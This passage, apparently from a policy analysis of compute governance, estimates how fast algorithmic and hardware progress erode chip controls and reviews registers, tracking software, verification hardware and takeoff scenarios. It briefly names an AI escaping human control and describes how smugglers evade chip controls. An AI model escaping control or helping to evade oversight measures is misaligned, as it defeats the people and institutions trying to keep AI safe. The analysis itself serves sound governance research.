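| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Savings from identified inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | None for the yearly rate |
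| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to predict text equally well, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, leaving out distilled ones | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Epoch AI | Author's guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with a capability somebody has already reached | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |

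*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This is the price customers pay to run models, and it reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms.

The rate of algorithmic progress that matters for compute rules depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. If a company has built one and sells access to it, an unmonitored group can train on the model's outputs, and the catch-up figures apply. If nobody has built one, which is the aim of the ban that Barnett describes, the group has no such outputs to train on, and the frontier estimates of about 2x to 9x are a better guide.

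### What a fixed budget buys

Hardware progress is slower than algorithmic progress and much better measured. Epoch AI, in a page updated in November 2026, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Comparisons over longer periods give similar rates. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so Epoch AI calculates that it is 37 times as cost-effective. That is about 1.5x a year over nine years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same rate for computing hardware over the past six decades.

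The main reason to expect this to continue is that long record. Current prices also have some room to fall. Most AI hardware spending goes to Nvidia, which earns high margins, and some chips that Google and others design for themselves already offer more performance per dollar. Stronger competition could push prices down for several years even if chips improved more slowly.

Hardware progress may slow for two reasons. Much of the past improvement came from shrinking transistors, which can't continue indefinitely. Memory has also become the largest part of an AI chip's cost. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports Epoch AI's estimate that memory made up 63% of component costs in the last quarter of 2025, a share that could rise if supplies tighten. If memory doesn't get cheaper, faster processors will lower the total price by less. But the memory figure reflects one shortage,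 so it is weak evidence about the 2040s.

Uncertainty about how fast performance per dollar will grow matters much more over twenty years than over five. Suppose a group can afford sixteen H100s today. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.5x a year, the same budget will buy the equivalent of about 120 H100s in five years and over 50,000 in twenty. At 1.2x a year, it will buy the equivalent of about 40 in five years and 600 in twenty.

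### The time until unmonitored compute is enough

The two rates combine in a short formula. Let R be required compute now, U unmonitored compute now, a the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and h the yearly growth in the compute that a fixed budget buys outside the rules. After t years, required compute is R / a^t and unmonitored compute is U × h^t. They meet at the time T when

R / a^T = U × h^T

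so that (a × h)^T = R / U, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(R/U) / (ln a + ln h)

For a worked example, let R be 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a stand-in, five times the US reporting threshold of 2023, since nobody knows the true figure for any dangerous capability. Let the unmonitored group own sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers, and use them at 40% of peak speed for a year:

U = 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

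Required compute is then 2,500 times unmonitored compute. The table shows how long that gap lasts if h is 1.37, a deliberately cautious rate below the recent 1.49, and if h is 1, which represents a rule that caps the total performance anyone may own without registering. Better chips don't help the group under such a cap, because a faster cluster would have to be registered.

| Algorithmic progress (a) | Years until the gap closes, h = 1.37 | Years until the gap closes, h = 1 | Time the cap adds |
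|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 7.4 | 10.5 | 38 months |
| 3x | 5.5 | 7.1 | 19 months |
| 6x | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8 months |
| 16x | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 to 4 months |
| 60x | 1.8 | 1.9 | Under 2 months |

The cap causes a useful delay if algorithms improve slowly, but almost none at the catch-up rates, where better methods close nearly all of the gap. For the same reason, the choice of h matters little. Using an h of 1.49 instead of 1.37 shortens the 5.5 years by less than four months and the 1.8 years by about two weeks.

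Changes to the size of the gap have a similarly modest effect. If the dangerous model needed ten times as much compute, the gap would last 1.6 years longer at 3x but only six months longer at 60x. Lowering the number of unregistered H100s a group may own from sixteen to one would add two years at 3x and a little over seven months at 60x, but officials would then have to track almost every AI chip in the country.

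A larger secret project starts much closer to its goal. The hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example could do 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, which is one-eighteenth of R. That gap closes in two years at 3x and in eight months at 60x.

T is when the group could start a training run with a chance of success. The sixteen-chip run takes a year, so the finished model would appear about a year after T. The formula also assumes that a stays constant, although AI-assisted research could speed it up, and that efficiency gains continue until the compute needed has fallen 2,500-fold. There is only limited evidence for reductions that large. GPT-4 was the first model in Scher's data to pass 20 points on the index, and the compute needed to pass that level then fell about 8.6x a year for 28 months, or roughly 150-fold in total.

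The usable window is the part of *T* that remains after a measure's lead time. If a rule takes two years to put in place, the window in the first version of the example is three and a half years at 3x and about six months at 16x. At 60x, the gap closes before the rule takes effect. Barnett accepts that chip controls alone can't be enough. He thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, which would lower *a* directly.

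### Chips spread over decades

The formula is based on a small group buying unmonitored compute in today's market. If dangerous capabilities are decades away, that market will have changed by the time they arrive.

Compute controls could weaken if the number of chip makers grows. While there are only a few, Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find chips already sold. He doesn't expect a cheaper way of making chips to disperse the industry soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. This is much more reassuring if the danger arrives in 2030 than if it arrives in 2045, by which time the factories that several governments now subsidise could have made the industry less concentrated. Ansari already describes a narrowing window in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical.

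Old chips are a second problem, because data centres sell or discard them when they replace their hardware. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If one in a thousand of its chips went missing when they were replaced, the lost chips could do 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% use, about as much as GPT-4's training took. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, which makes a large hidden cluster easier to notice but won't help much in finding a small one.

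Barnett adds that smuggled chips leave few records, and that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Even if monitored data centres hold a large majority of the world's compute, controls could still fail if the rest is enough for a dangerous training run. He thinks that once chips are widespread, this may be practically irreversible.

Falling hardware prices could eventually bring home computers under compute controls. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.37 a year, a chip that costs $30,000 today will cost $1,000 in about eleven years. At a factor of 1.49, it will take eight and a half. A limit on unregistered performance would then apply to people buying computers for games, and the government would have to either freeze the performance of home computers or raise the limit. Barnett suggests that compute-based governance would probably become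 infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even before then, developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters, which would increase unmonitored compute without any one site being large enough to attract attention.

### The gap at the moment of discovery

The usual reply is that the largest training runs are growing too. They have grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* gives about 4x, and attributes it to hardware improving 1.5x a year and spending growing 2.5x. Cheaper hardware helps a hidden group as much as a large company, so only the growth in spending widens the gap between them.

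This affects T for capabilities that nobody has reached yet. If a capability first appears a year later than expected, the company that discovers it will have a lead 2.5 times as large over a group with a fixed budget. With h at 1.37, the gap takes about eight months longer to close at 3x and about two and a half months longer at 60x.

Spending on training runs can't grow 2.5x a year for long. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $9.5 trillion in ten years. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, the gap between the leaders and everyone else stays roughly constant.

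The value of compute rules on long timelines therefore depends on why a capability comes late. If it comes late because nobody could previously afford enough compute, the first developer will be using one of the largest clusters in the world, and the gap will be about as wide as it ever gets. If it comes late because nobody had the right idea, the chips needed could have been common for years, and the first developer might be a university department. The earlier example of a capability that nobody can build until 2045, when the rules have long stopped working, assumes a missing idea. Barnett treats a radically more efficient method as speculative, but says it could make training thresholds obsolete.

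### What defenders can do with the delay

When compute is the obstacle to a capability, the companies that spend the most reach it first, and T is how long everyone else takes to follow. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 that governments should use this delay to prepare society for capabilities they can't contain forever. On this view, a rule that fails after five years may still have served its purpose if that was enough time to prepare.

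Whether the delay is enough depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the patch in days, though some of its customers will take months to install it. Replacing the control systems of water plants, or building the capacity to make vaccines quickly, takes years. A T of 5.5 years leaves time for some of that work, but 1.8 years leaves very little. Where no adequate defence exists, the delay only postpones the harm.

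Defenders also need to know when T has started. If a company builds a dangerous system in secret, the public may learn of it only when copies appear elsewhere, after much of T has passed. Rules that require large developers to report their training runs and test their models can provide a warning at the start of T, even if they can't stop the later spread.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the standard account of compute governance, said in a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that he expected compute controls to gain some years but not to work forever. The interview's summary estimated that a home computer would take a decade or two to match what was then an AI supercomputer. Replacing the sixteen H100s in the worked example with one gives a shorter time, 7.5 years at 3x and 2.4 years at 60x.

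After that, according to Heim and his host, Rob Wiblin, only defensive AI run by governments and large companies, whose models should remain better than those of criminals, could provide lasting safety. Wiblin described systems that would watch the internet for attacks and respond too fast for people to be involved. Both found the prospect "more terrifying than reassuring". Heim thought the outcome could be less dramatic, since few people want to cause mass harm and ordinary monitoring of data centres might catch many who do.

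Companies can also lengthen the delay by publishing less. Leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their latest algorithms by the time of Heim's interview, although according to its summary, this was expected to extend the period of control only briefly. In the formula, secrecy lowers *a* for outsiders because they have to rediscover what the leaders know. Cutting their rate from 16x to 6x would lengthen *T* in the worked example from 2.5 to 3.7 years.

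Secrecy protects methods better than results. A rival who learns that something is possible can focus its research there, and anyone with access to a model can train another model on its answers. Epoch AI suggests this may be part of how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. A company that wants to slow its rivals therefore has to control who can use its best models as well as what its researchers publish.

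## Which compute measures could be in place within a few years

A gap that closes in four years is worth little to a rule that takes three years to arrive. A measure's lead time has four parts:

lead time = design + law + manufacture + spread

The time needed to put a compute measure in place can be estimated by adding the time for design, law, manufacture and spread. Design is the engineering work, from writing a reporting form to laying out a new circuit. Law is the time a government takes to obtain the powers it needs and write the regulations. Manufacture lasts until a factory ships equipment that complies, and spread lasts until that equipment makes up most of the compute in use. A reporting rule needs no new chips, so its last two parts are close to zero, while a change to the chip itself needs all four. Adding the parts assumes that each one waits for the one before, but engineers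 can shorten the total by starting work before lawmakers vote.

The legal part alone can take days or years. On 15 May 2025, eight members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some mechanism to detect whether the chips have gone to forbidden destinations. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it becomes law that month, the process will have taken nineteen months. Other bills fail, as the Gain AI Act did in 2025, when Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to keep it out of that year's defence bill. That act would have given American companies first claim on AI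 chips.

The Commerce Department moved much faster when it used powers it already had. Its rule on renting AI chips to foreign companies took effect three days after its release on 16 November 2026. Those three days don't include the time spent drafting, which is hard to see from outside, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited".

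### Reports, registers and customer checks

The quickest measures to put in place are mostly reporting rules for training runs above a FLOP threshold or data centres above a certain size. Reports alone don't let officials stop anything, and Ansari found that officials still have to take the developers' figures on trust.

The best evidence of how quickly such measures can be introduced is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on large training runs and large clusters. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and owners had to report its location and total computing power. The requirement needed no new technology, but it rested on an executive order, which Biden's successor revoked less than fifteen months later. The EU's requirement to notify regulators of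 models above 10^25 FLOP is set in legislation and has applied since August 2025. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A chip register needs a reliable way to identify each chip, reports from everyone who sells or moves one, and inspectors who can check the register's entries against the hardware. The Chip Security Act would supply part of the legal basis. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version the bill's sponsor proposed in June, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every exported AI chip and require sellers and shippers to provide the necessary information. The department would have one year from enactment to issue its final rule, so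 a register could start around the end of 2027 if the bill passes in December 2026.

The same text allows but does not require the department to keep such a record. Rehman argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that it should be required, because the records would help to verify a future treaty as well as to catch smugglers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the whole act would require only ten more staff and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

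Smugglers may also deceive a register's inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a case in which US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The smugglers allegedly used false paperwork and empty server cases, which an inspector who only counted boxes would not have noticed, and sent the real machines onward after the inspections.

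Rehman points out a related weakness in the bill: it allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the point matches ordinary practice in nuclear inspections, since an owner with plenty of warning could move the evidence. Investigators in the United States and Singapore have spent more than a year examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer suspected of diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every one of its GPUs there. A register with its own inspectors would give investigators a count that doesn't come from the seller.

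Customer checks by cloud providers cover chips that are used remotely. A company that can't import chips may rent them in another country, and only the provider knows who the customer is. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country on a US restricted list. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

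At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, roughly half the compute used to train GPT-4. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers might stay under it at every provider while using 7,000 chips in total.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027, a 90-day window, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule needs little time to spread across hardware because it covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting those chips to a restricted company, it needs a licence even though the original sale was legal.

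The rule also presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use when a data centre won't share information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). US-headquartered companies are exempt from the new licence requirement when they take chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but they must report monthly.

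These checks establish who the customer is, but little about what the customer is computing. A group in London that rents 20,000 chips to train a dangerous model would pass every check. The same records could support a broader rule, such as one requiring providers to report any customer above a threshold, whatever its nationality. Such a rule would need new legal powers but little new technology.

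### Software on chips already sold

Software can show where a chip is, commonly by measuring network delay. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but can't make it appear nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise the owner could move the chip and leave another computer near the known location to reply in its place.

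Nvidia already has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this. Nvidia describes it as a program that customers install on their own servers, where it reads data about each GPU and sends it to a central service. Customers can see their chips grouped by site, along with power use, temperature and how busy each chip is. The program also checks the integrity of each chip's firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) every day. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a built-in certificate, and Nvidia's server compares the measurement with the expected value.

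Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's three latest generations of chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the service can list an H100 in its inventory but can't verify that nobody has tampered with it.

Such measures are quick to engineer. A writer on an AI safety forum estimated in 2026, from experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, that firmware and software changes take a few weeks at best and realistically one to two months. Manufacturers can make these changes at almost any point in production. This is one person's estimate, but Nvidia's behaviour is consistent with it.

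Getting people to use the software has taken longer. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 alone.

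Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can use Fleet Intelligence to monitor chips but not to switch them off. Jacobs also argued, when the software was still optional, that smugglers would decline to install it. The new requirement closes part of that loophole, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse. A smuggled chip that sends no data will also go unnoticed unless somebody expects data from it, so location software works much better alongside a register. Huizenga's text would allow for this, since the department could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

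In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account second-hand, from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia never put the statement in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Its decision two weeks later to make its own tracking software mandatory for many customers is better evidence that tracking is feasible than Foster's recollection, although it doesn't show that the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

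The law may also take effect in time but with a weak mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office notes that audits, legal attestations and location trackers could each satisfy the bill, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The department could also waive the requirements if it decided that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

### New components and new chips

A government can't tell from a chip's location whether a cluster is training a model or only running one, so checking this would require new hardware. The forum writer describes one proposal, which draws on 2023 work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. A small extra processor on the circuit board would compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each set of model weights that passes to the main chip. Training changes the weights at every step, so a run of 100,000 steps would leave something like 100,000 different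 fingerprints. A chip used only to answer users' questions would load the same few sets of weights repeatedly.

The writer concedes that the method isn't perfect. A cloud provider that serves thousands of customized models might look a little like a developer training a model, and an owner with physical access could try to bypass the extra processor. But the method would give inspectors a record of the kind of work being done without showing them the model.

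The same writer thought that adding such a processor to a board could take only a few months of design, while changes to the memory would depend on very tight supplies. The main constraint is the production calendar. The writer thought that software changes could reach most Vera Rubin chips, which Nvidia is now selling, and that board changes might be ready for Feynman, the next generation, due in 2028. No American law requires such a component, and Huizenga's version states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

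Data centres can also be fitted with separate verification equipment, without changes to the chips. The fullest study of this approach is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which considers how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. In one scheme, each side would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in its data centres, and the two sides would build a jointly verified data centre that could run checks on sensitive information without revealing it. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made serious efforts. Their summary rates such rules as unverifiable if adopted today, but verifiable after five years of such work.

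The estimate is more cautious than it may look because Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that a treaty has to cover secret military and intelligence uses of AI. A regulator checking companies in its own country could accept simpler equipment, since it can send inspectors and demand documents. However, the estimate depends on "serious effort", which is a demanding condition, and the equipment has to be good enough for a government that expects the other side to cheat.

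Harack and colleagues point to missile treaties as a precedent. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more kinds of agreement politically possible and helped bring about the 1987 treaty that banned an entire class of missiles.

Changes to the chip itself take longest and could do the most. A circuit inside the processor could count the operations the processor performs, stop it from working without a valid licence, or limit how many other chips it connects to. Such a circuit would be much harder for owners to remove than software. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that leading chips already contained much of the necessary functionality, but that manufacturers would have to make it harder to defeat.

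The forum writer estimates that chip-level changes would take more than two years, so the earliest chips that could include them would be Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, and only if Nvidia accepted the changes immediately and the engineers already knew how to build them. Neither condition had been met by December 2026. Two years from then is the end of 2028, so a decision made now would probably come too late for the first Feynman chips.

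Huizenga's bill does not direct the department to require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. It does provide for stronger mechanisms later, but the department has two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirements could come as late as December 2030. Rehman found that the deadlines had lengthened since the original bill of May 2025, from one year to two for the assessment and from 180 days to a year for the basic mechanism. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence before it could connect.

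### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Measures that depend on new hardware take effect gradually, as compliant chips accumulate. Suppose the world's stock of compute doubles every d months and every chip made after a certain date complies. After t months, the stock is 2^(t/d) times its original size. The old chips still amount to one unit, so their share is 2^(−t/d), and the share made after the date is

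compliant share = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

If the stock of compute doubles every six months and all new chips comply with a requirement, compliant chips make up 94% of the stock after 24 months. If it doubles every twelve months, they make up 75%. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the stock had been doubling about every seven months since 2022. At that rate, compliant chips would pass half of the stock after seven months and 90% after about 23. These figures ignore retirements, which would raise the compliant share a little.

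Hardware rules therefore spread faster when compute grows quickly. But the formula assumes that every new chip complies, and an export rule covers only part of production. If half of all new chips stayed in the United States, outside the rule, coverage after 24 months would be 45% instead of 91%.

The table combines these figures for a government that decides at the end of 2026. The hardware dates assume that the law causes no further delay and that compute keeps doubling every seven months.

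| Measure | Time until it starts | Needs new chips? | Covers most of the compute it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large runs and sites | About 3 months | No | 2027 |
| Register of exported chips | Up to 1 year | No | 2028, except for chips officials can't trace |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | In force since November 2026 | No | 2027 |
| Location and integrity software | 1–2 months of engineering, up to 1 year for the law | No, but integrity checks need Blackwell or later | 2027–2028 |
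| Extra component on the board | 2028 | Yes | 2030 |
| Verification equipment in data centres | A few years | No | 2029–2032, given serious effort |
| Change to the chip | 2029 | Yes | 2031 |

Even when compliant chips make up most of the world's stock, the older chips can still provide a dangerous amount of compute. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents on the day that compliant chips first ship. After 24 months, those 20 million are only 9% of the stock, but they all still exist. The required compute in the earlier example was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 40,000 H100-equivalents can perform in a year at 40% of peak speed. That is one in 500 of the old chips, and fewer than one in 5,000 of all chips by then. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the number of chips needed falls to about 4,400 over the same two years.

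Each seven months of delay doubles the number of chips that will never contain the hardware mechanism, so changes to new chips can't be enough on their own. Most old chips are in large data centres owned by well-known companies, where registers, software and separate verification equipment can cover them. Chips that leave these data centres before anyone has recorded them are harder to govern, which is a reason to build the register early even if better hardware takes until 2030.

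### The argument that there is too little time

Rehman's reaction to the December 2027 deadline for basic chip security was "I don't know if we'd survive". People who expect very short timelines sometimes go further and conclude that compute governance is a waste of effort. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. AI able to replace a company's research staff will arrive in 2027.
2. No useful compute measure can be ready by then.
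3. Governments can't move much faster than usual.
4. Measures that arrive afterwards are worthless.

Most forecasters outside the AI Futures Project expect comparable milestones later, so the date is the most familiar point of dispute. Anyone who gives 2027 a 40% chance still has to plan for the other 60%, in which measures that take three or four years may well be ready in time.

Some useful measures can be ready within a year. Customer checks are already in force, Nvidia's software is spreading, and a reporting rule took about three months to set up in 2023. These measures have a serious gap, however, because almost all the recent American activity concerns chips abroad and companies from rival countries. Huizenga's text applies no requirement to chips inside the United States, and the remote-access rule concerns computing for companies from restricted countries. Neither would affect an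 American company that automates its research in its own data centres in Texas. Under a federal reporting rule, the government would at least know that the work was under way. The United States had such a rule until January 2025.

Verified agreements between rivals would take longer. The quick measures can't prove to China what an American data centre is computing, or prove to the United States what a Chinese one is. That needs the equipment that Harack and colleagues describe, which will not exist at scale in 2027. A government that believes only a verified international agreement would help therefore has good reason to worry about running out of time, but much less reason if it would be content with early warning and some control over who rents large clusters.

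Governments can speed up legislation and regulation more easily than engineering. In the three weeks from mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department issued its rule, Nvidia made tracking mandatory for many foreign customers, and the Chip Security Act cleared its last obstacle in the negotiations. These steps followed a scandal over Huang's reported ties to a businesswoman whose company was under investigation for export violations. A serious AI accident might similarly speed the adoption of measures that seem politically impossible today.

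Producing a chip takes more than two years, and a crisis won't shorten that to a few months. If governments want hardware to be available in an emergency, engineers have to design and test it beforehand. The forum writer reasons from short timelines that chip-level changes will probably come too late, and would start on software and board-level changes at once. Harack and colleagues also argue that early research would reduce the cost of later agreements and the security concerns about them.

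A measure that takes effect after the first company reaches the milestone can still be useful, depending on how fast AI advances from there. Other developers would still need time to follow. In the earlier example, a group with sixteen H100s took 3.7 years to close the gap when algorithms improved 6x a year. If research automation arrived in December 2027 and progress continued at about that pace, rules that took effect in 2030 would still restrain that group and others like it. But if the leading company went from an automated research staff to AI far beyond human experts in four months, a mechanism that reached most chips in 2031 would have no influence on that transition.

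## How takeoff speed changes the number of actors that rules must cover

A four-month takeoff would be too short to introduce new rules, but it might also be too short for most of the leader's competitors to catch up. A rival six months behind would still be working towards its first automated research staff when the leader already had AI far beyond human experts. If the transition took four years, many companies in several countries would reach dangerous capabilities before it ended, and rules would have to restrain all of them.

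### Counting the developers inside a takeoff

The argument needs two durations. The length of the takeoff, S, is the time the leader takes to get from A (an automated research staff) to B (AI beyond top human experts), the two milestones used earlier. A follower's lag, L, is the time between the leader's arrival at A and its own. When the leader reaches B, the number of developers that have reached at least A is

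N = 1 + the number of followers whose L is no longer than S

In a hypothetical race, the leader has rivals 2, 4, 6 and 12 months behind, and ten other developers are 24 months behind. The leader and its two closest rivals are American, the rival at six months is Chinese, the rival at twelve is French, and the ten others come from five more countries. The last column of the table gives the chance that all N developers obey a rule if each has an independent 95% chance of obeying it (0.95^N).

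| Takeoff | Developers at A or beyond when the leader reaches B | Countries | Chance that all of them comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1: the leader | 1 | 95% |
| 6 months | 4: the leader and the rivals at 2, 4 and 6 months | 2 | 81% |
| 18 months | 5: the rival at 12 months joins | 3 | 77% |
| 48 months | 15: the ten others join | 8 | 46% |

Lengthening the takeoff from 6 to 18 months adds one developer that rules must cover, while lengthening it from 23 to 24 months adds ten. The number therefore depends on how closely developers are bunched together as well as on takeoff speed.

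Each extra country needs its own law and inspectors, and rival governments will want to check on each other. Two governments form one pair, but eight form 28. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to let others track their chips, but he doubts that tracking can work at all if such states together hold a lot of hardware.

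The 95% figure is invented. A single violation also matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on training an uncontrollable AI fails the first time somebody breaks it, whereas a rule meant to slow the industry still mostly works if fourteen of fifteen developers comply. Developers' decisions aren't really independent either, since a company that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

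The table's count can mislead, because two years after the leader reaches A, all fifteen developers have reached it, whether the leader took one month to get to B or is still on its way. So a fast takeoff reduces the number of actors only if the leader's arrival at B settles the outcome. That could happen if an AI at that level escapes human control, or if the leader's government uses it to protect the public and police everyone else. Otherwise, regulators still have to deal with the other fourteen developers when they arrive.

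### How far behind the followers are

No developer has publicly reached A, so the evidence on lags comes from today's models. Most of it concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, while the strongest models overall are closed and American.

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The test is lenient because Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring the open-weight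 model to have the higher central score raises the lag to six months. Even six months may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests cyber attack skills more directly. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro performed like one released five months before it.

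The institute also ran both models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI gives an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

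Other tests give similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber index. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap is widening again. The British and American institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

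The leading American companies are closer to each other. On the index Epoch AI used for its estimate, Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155.3 two months earlier. Lags of two months for a close rival and six for a Chinese one are therefore realistic. With these lags, a takeoff shorter than about four months would probably end before any open-weight developer reached A, and one of eight months or more would probably give several of them time to reach it.

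Lags could change during a takeoff, however. A company with an automated research staff might keep its best model for its own use, and followers couldn't train on that model's outputs. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers can match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has recorded. Theft or departing staff could instead shorten the lags. Measured lags probably slightly understate the lags in a takeoff, because the leader may be secretive and known benchmark biases make lags look shorter.

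### How many developers there are

Epoch AI lists 33 models publicly disclosed through mid-2025 that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the EU threshold. They come from twelve developers, of which seven are American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed 10^25 FLOP.

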